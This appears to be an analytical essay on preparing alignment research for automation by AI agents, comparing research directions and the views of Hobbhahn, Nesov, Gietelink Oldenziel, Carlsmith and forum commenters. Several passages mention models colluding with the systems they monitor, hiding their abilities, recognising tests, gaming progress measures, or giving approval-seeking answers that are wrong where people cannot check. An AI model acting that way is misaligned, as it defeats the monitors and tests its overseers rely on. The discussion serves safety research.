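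The relative value of two directions is probably the hardest input to estimate. Suppose a group thinks there is a 75% chance that q − r is 0.5 and a 25% chance that it is −0.5. The expected difference is then 0.25, and the benefit of the access agreement falls to 10.75, almost exactly its extra cost. A group therefore has to be fairly confident in a direction before spending a year of work on it, unless the item would help several directions at once.

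### Which problems suit automated researchers

As AI makes building easier, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* argues, the main question becomes what people should build first. Researchers who plan to hand alignment problems to AI systems have suggested five questions for comparing directions:

1. How easily could people mistake weak results for progress? A few years ago, interpretability researchers could often explain about half of what was happening in some part of a network's behaviour. This made for interesting papers, but the part that matters for safety may be in the last 1%. Agents could produce many more results like these before anyone noticed the problem.

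2. Can many agents work on it at once? Control researchers can run separate experiments without waiting for one another. Agent foundations has a few central problems that people may need to solve before they can do much else, so a thousand extra agents might not help.

3. Does it divide into short tasks? The relevant length, according to *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, is that of the smallest units that people can't usefully break down further. Work can suit many agents and still consist of long tasks. Agents can build a hundred datasets at the same time, for example, but each one may take weeks.

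4. How directly would success help to align much more capable systems? Somebody could try to prevent scheming by making a model resist every possible attack, or by finding the parts of the network that determine its goals and protecting those. If agents sped up both projects equally, the narrower one would probably solve the problem sooner.

5. Can AI companies see why it matters? Companies will probably control most of the AI labour when alignment research becomes automatable. Even if infra-Bayesianism, part of the learning-theoretic agenda, were the best route to alignment, no company is likely to give it all of its automated researchers. The Alignment Research Center's theoretical work may be easier to explain to them.

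Infrastructure can improve some of these answers. Better tests make it harder to mistake weak results for progress, precise problem statements can break a large question into shorter tasks, and a working demonstration gives a company a reason to pay attention. But tools can't do much when a central problem has to be solved first, or when the question itself is irrelevant. The best candidates are therefore directions that would clearly help with very capable systems but are hard to check or explain today.

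Outside groups can probably do the most for directions whose tools companies would be willing to use but wouldn't think of building. Debate seems to fit this description better than infra-Bayesianism does. If companies already understand a direction, they will probably build its tools themselves, so an outside group adds little. If they see no point in it, an outside group can build tools that would otherwise be missing, but companies may not assign any agents to use them.

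### Overlooked or abandoned?

AE Studio tries to deal with uncertainty about which directions will work by testing many of them. The consultancy says it began in 2016 and worked on brain-computer interfaces before adopting its "neglected approaches" strategy for alignment in 2022. It pays for the research partly from consulting profits. AE Studio currently describes the strategy as taking "many shots on goal", and says it provides researchers with engineers, managers and computing power so that they can quickly find out which ideas work.

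The ideas vary a lot. One project trains models to represent themselves and others in similar ways, which the researchers hope will make the models less deceptive. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* also lists a paper that applies ideas from mechanics to language models and another on models' reports of subjective experience. A benchmark for one of these would be of little use for the others, but the same engineers can build prototypes for all of them.

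Many unlikely ideas can together offer a reasonable chance of success. If 20 ideas each have a 3% chance of working, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 46%. If each has a 1% chance, this falls to 18%. The ideas may also fail together if they share a mistaken assumption, such as that we can learn much about later models from tests on today's. A good idea helps only if people can recognize it, which requires a decent test.

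AE Studio supports its strategy with its own survey, in which fewer than one in ten leading alignment researchers expected current methods to solve the core problem before AI reaches human-level generality. The result is a reason to look for other methods, but it isn't evidence that the overlooked ones are better.

To judge whether a direction lacks tools or promise, a group could start by asking people why they stopped working on it. If they left because each experiment took months or no suitable model existed, better tools might change the result. If they had adequate tools and simpler methods kept performing better, that is stronger evidence against the direction. Debate has progressed slowly partly for lack of benchmarks, so its slow progress is weaker evidence against the idea. Google DeepMind's decision to reduce its work on sparse autoencoders is stronger evidence against them, at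 least for detecting harmful requests, because they already had excellent tools.

Few people understand some directions well enough to assess them. Most researchers, for example, have never learned the mathematics of the learning-theoretic agenda well enough to reject it, so their lack of interest is weak evidence about its merit. Before anyone builds software for such a direction, a group could pay a few capable outsiders to study it for a month and write down the best case for and against it.

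A small pilot can also help, but one result shouldn't settle the decision. Suppose 20% of neglected directions deserve more effort, and a pilot succeeds for 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Among 100 directions, 12 that deserve more effort and 8 that don't would pass, so a success raises the chance that a direction deserves more effort from 20% to 60%. A failure lowers it only to 10%. The access agreement in the earlier example needed slightly more than 75% confidence, so one successful pilot wouldn't be enough. A second success would raise the chance to 90%, if the two pilots didn't share weaknesses.

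### Bringing strategy research forward

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) suggests bringing forward the automation of "macrostrategy", a subject where expert judgement is especially scarce. Macrostrategy is research on the largest questions about how the future should go, such as what rights digital beings should have and which new technologies will be dangerous. Forethought's researchers think preparation could make capable AI help with these questions available 3 to 6 months earlier, and that even this could matter a great deal.

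Forethought wants benchmarks, training data, software that helps models reason better about strategy, and ways for AI researchers to build on one another's work. It also suggests training people to manage AI researchers, arranging future computing power and priority access to models, and getting decision-makers to say they will consider the results. The last step is easy to overlook, but good advice is useless if persuading decision-makers to read it takes longer than the time left to act on it.

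The researchers want to start on the data now because people will need a long time to make it. There are few examples of excellent strategic thinking for a model to learn from, and few questions with known answers. Ordinary raters may also reward an agreeable argument over a good one. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have collected ratings of conceptual arguments from thoughtful people, but Forethought thinks training would need dozens of times more human evaluations. It suggests recruiting graduate students in fields such as philosophy.

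The estimate of 3 to 6 months is a judgement with no calculation behind it, and the researchers say they aren't sure of the technical details. Progress in general AI models could also make the special datasets unnecessary. But models still did poorly on *TASTE*, which also asks for judgement that is hard to check, so the shortage seems real. Even if the datasets were never large enough for training, the benchmarks would still show when a model had become good enough to consult.

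Data shortages might slow other AI research less. In an abstract in Forethought's *Our research*, Tom Davidson argues that data bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, but wouldn't prevent it. If he is right, capabilities could keep improving while strategy and conceptual alignment research is delayed by a lack of examples that only experts can supply.

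People also have to choose between preparing to automate strategy research and doing the research themselves. If there is a 50% chance that AI systems will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, human work on it now keeps about half its value. At 90%, it keeps about a tenth. For many questions, 90% confidence is hard to justify, because outside researchers may not get access to the best systems, the answer may be needed sooner than expected, or AI may become good at engineering well before philosophy. Some human work also helps with automation, since people who have tried to answer a question are better at judging an agent's attempt.

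### Tools that also speed up capabilities

In the comparison with space travel, the most useful work before the launch is building better engines. The equivalent in AI research is making AI more capable, so that it can do everything else sooner. For alignment, this could defeat the purpose of waiting, because more capable systems are also the source of the danger. Researchers who plan to do most of their safety work just before research is automated may also misjudge when that will happen and start too late.

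Infrastructure for alignment research can have the same effect by accident. Software that coordinates a hundred alignment agents would work just as well for agents that make models more powerful. A dataset that teaches models to judge alignment proposals could teach them to judge other research proposals too. Capabilities researchers may benefit more from a shared tool, because they have more money, more agents and clearer measures of success.

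AE Studio prefers methods that improve both alignment and capabilities, partly because if alignment makes a model better at its job, further training should strengthen that alignment instead of removing it. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* also argues that alignment research can give developers a competitive edge, so they don't have to treat safety as a burden.

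Companies would adopt such methods more readily. But if a method clearly improves products, a company has good reason to pay for it, and an outside group should expect somebody else to build it. The shared benefit might also bring dangerous systems closer. In the access example, the benefit exceeded the cost by 6.7 units, so side effects that did more than 6.7 units of harm would reverse the decision. AE Studio's preference therefore makes more sense for getting a finished method adopted than for choosing which neglected direction to build infrastructure for.

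The order in which capabilities arrive may matter more than the overall speed. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* argues that people have some control over when particular AI applications become available, and that even a small speed-up could bring a protective application ahead of a dangerous one. A tool that brings an alignment method forward by six months and dangerous systems forward by one month would then be worth building, but it would be harmful if those numbers were reversed.

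Before building something, a group can ask whether a capabilities team would want it. Such a team would gladly take general software for running agents, but would have little use for a collection of models with planted flaws or a set of questions for testing human judges in debates. Specialized items like these are often the ones nobody else will build, so a group that chooses them gives up little and avoids some of the unwanted help to capabilities work. If a general tool is unavoidable, a company could let its safety researchers use it for a month before anyone else, though that wouldn't help much with a problem that takes years.

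## Whether tools or direct results matter more

A researcher who spends this year building a dataset for future agents can't spend it proving theorems, running experiments or finding better ways to supervise AI. The proposal assumes the dataset is the better use of her time. Alignment researchers have argued about this since at least early 2025, mostly in forum posts and comments. They have little data and several of their numbers are guesses, but it is fairly clear from their arguments what the choice depends on.

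### Preparing the tools

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues for early preparation in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. He expects AI companies to automate capabilities research regardless of what anyone else does, and doubts that people can keep superhuman systems safe without AI help. He also thinks a period of three months to three years could largely determine whether AI turns out well. A company that enters that period unprepared and asks an AI system to "solve alignment" will have given a vague task to a system it has no reason to trust, and may be unable to tell whether the system's plan is good.

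Hobbhahn distinguishes automating pipelines from automating research. In a pipeline, people design a procedure and AI systems carry it out. For example, a company may want to use a trusted model to monitor a more capable one. Before the next model is ready, the safety team can write tests of whether it would collude with the system it monitors, hides its abilities, or is badly misaligned. If the new model passes, the team can use it as a monitor the same day. Coding tools such as Cursor already improve in this way whenever a new model comes out.

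Automating research means that AI systems also come up with the ideas. Hobbhahn was much more sceptical that the models of the time could do this, but he thought people could prepare by writing down well-defined projects and finding measures of progress that agents can't easily game. One reader suggested treating each measure like published software, with numbered versions so that nobody compares scores across them, a hidden portion to reveal gaming, and a bounty for anyone who raises the score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

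His most detailed plans are for testing, attacking and monitoring models, where people already have procedures to automate. He thinks pipelines would make little difference for now to scalable oversight, which covers debate and other methods of supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. He recommends lists of projects and ways to evaluate new methods for that area instead. His argument therefore supports infrastructure for neglected directions, but mostly questions and tests rather than software.

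Hobbhahn expects AI systems as capable as top safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still thinks it is worth doing, because a head start of a few months or years would let each generation of AI immediately help with the safety of the next. A commenter who was raising money for this kind of work guessed that setting everything up could take more than two years. That guess may be too high, because the commenter had an interest in giving a long estimate and agents have since become much better at writing software.

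Other researchers doubt that shared tools are worth much. Oliver Daniels-Koch suggested, as a contrarian idea he didn't really believe, that research fads such as sparse autoencoders are useful even when they disappoint, because the excitement leads people to build reusable tools. A commenter replied that building infrastructure is "hugely overrated in research", and that the existing code for sparse autoencoders is often so bad that rewriting it over a weekend would be better than using it. The machine learning researcher leogao similarly observes that people doing novel research spend most of their time fixing stupid problems, however experienced they are. If that is right, tools will always lag behind the newest research, because researchers don't know what an experiment needs until they try it.

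But the people who need a library most are those who can't rewrite it in a weekend. Newcomers accounted for much of the effect in the studies of mice, satellite images and the Kinect, and a newcomer to interpretability might take months to write the same code. The complaint is also much weaker for questions, expert judgements and hidden tests than for software.

Some readers had a different worry about Hobbhahn's plan. If people automate empirical alignment research but not its theoretical foundations, they may start rapid self-improvement without any theory that would still hold for a superintelligence. One of them thought automated interpretability was especially likely to cause this. The objection is a reason to prepare neglected theoretical directions too, even though they are harder to prepare.

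### Unfinished research as preparation

Agent foundations might need decades of human work before it has any practical use. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that working on it now is worthwhile even if AI takes over research in two years, because future AI systems could continue the work.

He argues that an unfinished agenda gives people something to direct those systems towards. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which directions deserve attention. Better understanding also lets people write better instructions, so any progress made before research is automated helps. This holds even if there is no chance that human researchers will have decades to finish.

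This works only if agents can continue the work, people can trust them to, and the unfinished agenda points in roughly the right direction. Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on the post, argued that short timelines probably make this kind of research about a tenth as useful, but he gave no calculation, so the figure is a guess.

Plausible assumptions can give a tenfold reduction in value or a much smaller one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that agents will be capable and trustworthy enough to continue an agenda in time, and a 40% chance that somebody then assigns them to it. If the notes are also half as useful to agents as they would have been to human successors, the product of the three numbers is 0.1. If all three numbers are 0.8, the product is 0.51, so the value roughly halves.

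Even a tenfold reduction wouldn't settle what people should work on, because a theoretical direction that would otherwise have been 20 times as valuable as the alternatives would still be twice as valuable. Charbel-Raphaël doubts that agent foundations has such an advantage, and points out that time spent on it can't go to current systems or policy. He also worries that a flawed agenda could mislead the agents that inherit it, and that theorists have a motive to believe their work will matter. The first two objections seem stronger. People who build tools have the same motive, and having it is weak evidence of who is right.

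Several commenters argued about whether anyone would assign agents to an unpopular direction. Nikola Jurkovic thought that AI companies' leaders would mostly decide, so theorists should build their credibility and explain how their research would help. John Wentworth replied that outsiders could buy access to models nearly as good as the best ones and use them on whatever they liked, so learning to use AI researchers well mattered more than persuading executives. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research, leaving outsiders unable to compete. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models, and that if progress accelerates, a 90-day lag could equal the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

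So far, Wentworth seems mostly right about theory. Theoretical work needs few GPUs, and outsiders can already use open-weight models that aren't far behind the best closed ones. Teixeira's point applies more to directions that need large experiments. It also matters for the overall race, because agents run by outsiders could make good progress on agent foundations and still finish after somebody has built a dangerous system.

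A commenter, Mis-Understandings, noticed that Nesov's argument also assumes that directions that suit people will suit AI systems. If they might not, the most useful things to hand over are a way to check whether an approach works and early evidence about whether it can. Hobbhahn would recommend much the same.

### Human understanding as the scarce input

In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asks how human and AI work combine. He is responding to the claim that safety work done today hardly matters because most of the important work will happen at "crunch time", the period just before AI becomes extremely powerful.

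He thinks this claim assumes an additive model. Solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, people do some of it, AI does the rest, and what counts is the total. If H is the human input and A is the AI input, the research output R is:

R = H + A

In his alternative, people increasingly act as managers of AI researchers, and what limits progress is how well they can direct the agents and judge their results. The inputs then multiply:

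R = H × A

If the human input is 2 and the AI input is 50, one more unit of human input raises the sum from 52 to 53 but the product from 100 to 150. A year of human research therefore looks almost worthless under the additive model but like one of the best investments available under the multiplicative model. Gietelink Oldenziel says that on the multiplicative model, each unit of research experience people gain today is worth ten times as much at crunch time. That figure is also a guess, and he admits that both models are highly simplified.

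There are other possibilities. In a note on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) used a standard formula from economics called Cobb-Douglas:

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here q_n is the amount of code the researchers produce, q_o is the amount of other work, β is the share of time spent on coding, and Y is the research output. METR also considered a more general formula, CES, in which the ease of replacing one input with the other can vary. Both formulas could also describe human and AI input. The table weights the two inputs equally and, for CES, assumes that neither replaces the other very well.

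| How the inputs combine | Formula | H = 2, A = 50 | One more unit of human input | Twice the AI input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | H + A | 52 | 53 (+2%) | 102 (+96%) |
| Multiplicative | H × A | 100 | 150 (+50%) | 200 (+100%) |
| Cobb-Douglas | √(H × A) | 10 | 12.2 (+22%) | 14.1 (+41%) |
| CES with a bottleneck | 2HA / (H + A) | 3.8 | 5.7 (+47%) | 3.9 (+2%) |

Only the percentages are comparable between rows. In the multiplicative model, doubling either human understanding or the amount of AI doubles the output. In the last row, human understanding is the bottleneck, so doubling the number of agents barely increases the output. Someone who thinks human understanding is the scarce input probably has something like the last row in mind, even if they describe the relationship as multiplicative.

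In the multiplicative model, if nobody understands a neglected direction, human competence (H) is zero and any number of agents will produce nothing. A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post suggested that H can also be negative. This commenter could get useful answers from a language model only about things they almost knew already, because otherwise they couldn't recognize the convincing wrong answers that usually came first. If H is −1, 50 agents will take the research far off course.

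There is no reason to expect one formula to fit all of alignment research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses an economic model in which the effect of AI on a field depends on how much of the work AI does, how productive it is at that work, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. If AI does 90% of the tasks in a field and people do the other 10% at their usual speed, research goes at most ten times faster, even if AI does its share instantly. If AI does 99%, the limit is a hundred times faster.

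In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their scores. That looks more like the additive model, at least for people's suggestions, because the work was judged mostly by benchmarks. Directions without a score are probably closer to the multiplicative model. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, see AI as a tool for searching through possibilities, one that helps researchers without fully replacing them. They contrast strong design aids, such as the protein model AlphaFold, with what they call subtler tools for generating questions. Africa's claim that formalization and judgement are bottlenecks in alignment research fits this too.

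Adding agents may not increase the AI input as much as the simple formulas imply. *Does AI speed up research?* compares an agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. As of March 2026, agents could apparently find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's labour, but running the agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth of improvements. If agents can't solve a direction's main problems, a hundred of them will mostly find the same easy results as ten.

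The best reply to Gietelink Oldenziel is that AI systems may soon supply the understanding as well. One commenter expected that supervising agents, the way a professor supervises graduate students, would be a bottleneck only briefly. Thomas Kwa gives a reason it could last longer. An AI system that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. Five interventions of twelve minutes take as long as ten of six minutes. The people handling these failures would also need to know more.

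One reader asked whether current safety research is therefore more about training researchers than about its findings. Gietelink Oldenziel hadn't meant that, but accepted it as a fair reading and said both seemed important to him. Someone who took that reading seriously would care more about whether the people who worked on a project stay in the field than about whether its software survives.

### Improving oversight first

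The commenter who expected supervision to be a brief bottleneck suggested that researchers who want AI systems to solve their favourite problem at crunch time should work on oversight now, rather than study the problem to become better supervisors. The commenter used "oversight" to mean control, formal verification, debate, and monitoring a model's written reasoning and internal activations. Better oversight would let people use more powerful models for research without increasing the chance of a catastrophe.

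The commenter thought oversight would help more, even with the original problem, because fear of a catastrophe would limit researchers more than a shortage of experts would. Better oversight would also help other research directions. If it lets 20 directions each use a better model, it only has to help each one a little to be worth more than a tool that serves just one.

A commenter in the thread questioned whether "the same chance of catastrophe" means anything. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a disaster range from 99% to 0.0001%, and nobody has a scientific way to decide between them. The commenter argued that without fundamental research, nobody can show that better monitoring has made it safe to use a stronger model.

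The plan's defender replied that the relevant risk is the much narrower chance that a particular model, used in a particular way, causes a particular catastrophe, and that experts who have tested the model should disagree less about that. The sceptic answered that nobody can scientifically measure this probability either. The defender then proposed comparing two ways of using AI by whether a safety team is equally worried about them, rather than by whether their risks are equal.

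A company can often make a useful comparison without knowing the absolute risk. If one monitor catches 90% of simulated attacks and another catches 99%, the second lets through a tenth as many. But the sceptic has a good point about attacks that nobody has thought to simulate. A safety team that overlooks them could be equally unworried about two plans that are both dangerous.

Hobbhahn argues that because models may recognize a test, researchers need ways to measure and reduce that awareness before they can trust their alignment tests. They also need evidence that a monitor is trustworthy before they rely on it. If so, "oversight first" is too vague, because researchers can't trust some oversight tools until they have others.

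A commenter in the thread also sorted the problems that people should work on before crunch time into three groups:

- Problems that people have to solve before they can safely use AI to speed up research, which means scalable oversight.
- Problems that AI will have trouble speeding up, such as very conceptual work and policy.
- Problems that a few years of hard work could turn from difficult to speed up into easy to speed up, such as the Alignment Research Center's theory.

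This suggestion seems the most practical in the thread because it gives each direction a different reason for human attention. The proposed infrastructure is mainly for problems like the Alignment Research Center's, where more preparation would let agents take over. Purely conceptual problems need people to work on them directly, and oversight needs both infrastructure and direct work. But "a few years" may be longer than anyone has, and some of that time has already passed since the post was written in 2025.

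### Starting with what is easy to check

Supporters of oversight want better supervision before they rely heavily on agents. Carlsmith thinks agents can help produce that supervision if they start with research people can already check through experiments or formal proof. Humanity has a good record of judging such work in other sciences. AI companies also have commercial reasons to get it right, because automating biology or computer science involves many of the same problems.

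Agents could then test which kinds of debate help judges, improve tools for reading a model's internal activity, and study how training on easy tasks affects behaviour on hard ones. For example, if people can check physics answers at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they could train a model on level 1 and test whether it stays accurate at level 2. The result would be some evidence about how far to trust the model at level 3.

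Carlsmith doesn't think experiments are enough to build a superintelligence safely. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a system that does alignment research as well as top experts without first making major conceptual advances that nobody can test. His argument depends on this, because if building that system took a lot of AI help with conceptual research, people would already need such a system to build one.

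A commenter on his essay objected that a model could learn to give answers that look good to people instead of answers that are right. The model would pass every test at levels 1 and 2, where people can check its answers and only right answers look good. The two would differ only at level 3. Rewarding a model for human approval could be enough to cause this, even if the model isn't scheming.

Another commenter argued that even ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long certain brain chemicals take to be reabsorbed after their release, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The commenter thought one of the experiments rested on a mistaken assumption and wasn't measuring reabsorption at all. Repeating the experiments would presumably produce the same two figures, so somebody has to think about what the measurements mean to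 notice the mistake.

Carlsmith replied that he defines conceptual research by how people can check it rather than by the kind of thinking it takes. For example, an experiment could probably test an AI system's suggestion that the chemical leaves the gap between two cells before the cells reabsorb it. The commenter then pointed out that an expert can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but that there is often no way to check a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that other fields have similar problems, such as knowing whether an AI system has suggested the best available design for a new model.

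He is right that the problem isn't unique to alignment, but it may do more harm there. A company that misses a better model design loses some money, while one that misses a flaw in its safety argument may deploy a dangerous system. Another commenter noted that capabilities researchers can fall back on objective measures such as revenue, and can usually try again after a failure. Carlsmith largely agreed, and accepted that capabilities research might be easier to automate. Even if checkable alignment research eventually helps with the rest, it might do so too late.

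Evidence since then is mixed. Agents did well on the ten alignment failures, but models did poorly on *TASTE*, so their judgement still seems weaker than their ability to run experiments. Neither study had agents use their experimental skill to improve that judgement.

### Where they really disagree

Some of this disagreement is only about labels. When researchers turned a worry about supervision into the game of debate, they produced a direct result, since the game is a proposed solution that people can prove theorems about. They also produced a tool, because later researchers could run experiments without reinventing the game. Hobbhahn could call it a well-defined project, Nesov partial progress on an agenda, and Gietelink Oldenziel a gain in human understanding. All three would presumably have funded it. Supporters of oversight would have too, because debate is an oversight method.

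People also often have to do the research to find out which tool they need. For example, Google DeepMind's debate researchers added their word limit only after training went wrong, and someone building a debate benchmark from a written description of the game might well have left it out. DeepMind learned the same lesson from its work on sparse autoencoders, after a larger investment.

The opposite mistake is to do good research and leave nothing that other people or agents can use. Writing down failed attempts and reasons for choosing problems would take a small fraction of the research time and serve both Nesov's purpose and Hobbhahn's.

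The views lead to different choices when time is short. Suppose one of the three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda has a year left before agents take over most research. Hobbhahn's approach suggests turning the agenda into a list of small problems with checkable answers. Nesov's argument favors developing the theory further and explaining where it is going. On Gietelink Oldenziel's multiplicative model, the researcher might do better to teach the mathematics to a fourth person. The commenter who put oversight first would recommend leaving the agenda for a while, and someone persuaded by Carlsmith might help agents with experiments on how to judge theoretical work.

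These choices depend on whether agents can replace human understanding or only use it, whether anyone will assign agents to an unpopular theory, and whether skill at checkable research helps with research that is hard to check. Nobody knows the answers yet. Timing also matters. If agents learn to do conceptual research a month after they learn to do experiments, almost any preparation for the period in between is wasted, but that preparation would be very valuable with a gap of five years.

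### Observations that would help

| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the tools (Hobbhahn) | Teams with prepared tests and projects get useful safety work from a new model within days, while other teams take months | Agents build equally good tests and projects from scratch in a day |
| Continue unfinished research (Nesov) | Agents with an unfinished agenda get further than agents with only a description of the problem | Both groups do equally well, or nobody assigns agents to the agenda |
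| Build human understanding (Gietelink Oldenziel) | Experts gain much more than newcomers from having extra agents | Experts and newcomers gain the same amount |
| Improve oversight first (a commenter) | Companies keep strong models away from research because of the risk, then allow them once monitoring improves | Companies use the models anyway, or new monitoring misses the failures that matter |
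| Start with checkable work (Carlsmith) | Evaluation methods that agents develop through experiments also help experts find errors in conceptual work | The methods work only where people already know the answers |

Researchers could test the additive and multiplicative models by giving experts and newcomers the same open-ended alignment problem, varying the number of agents each person has, and asking other experts to grade the results without knowing who produced them. Suppose newcomers score 10 with one agent and 20 with ten, while experts score 30 with one. If the additive model is right, experts with ten agents should score about 40, because the extra agents contribute the same amount to everyone. If the multiplicative model is right, they should score about 60. The graders would need a scale on which 60 means twice as much progress as 30, which is hard to construct for theoretical work.

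Hobbhahn suggests a way for funders to test whether a safety method is worth automating. A new organization would get about $2.5 million: $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for computing for early experiments, and $400,000 for a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the last, up to $200,000. If the method improves predictably as spending rises, the funder pays for larger runs. Otherwise, the organization closes or tries something else. This would suit automated attacks on models much better than agent foundations, which has nothing comparable to scale up.

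Nesov's claim may be the easiest to test. Researchers could give two groups of agents the same theoretical problem, and give one group people's unfinished proofs, failed approaches and reasons for caring about the problem as well. Experts would then grade both groups' work blind. The notes would have to be unpublished, since the agents may already have learned anything public during training, but most theorists probably have abandoned drafts they could use.
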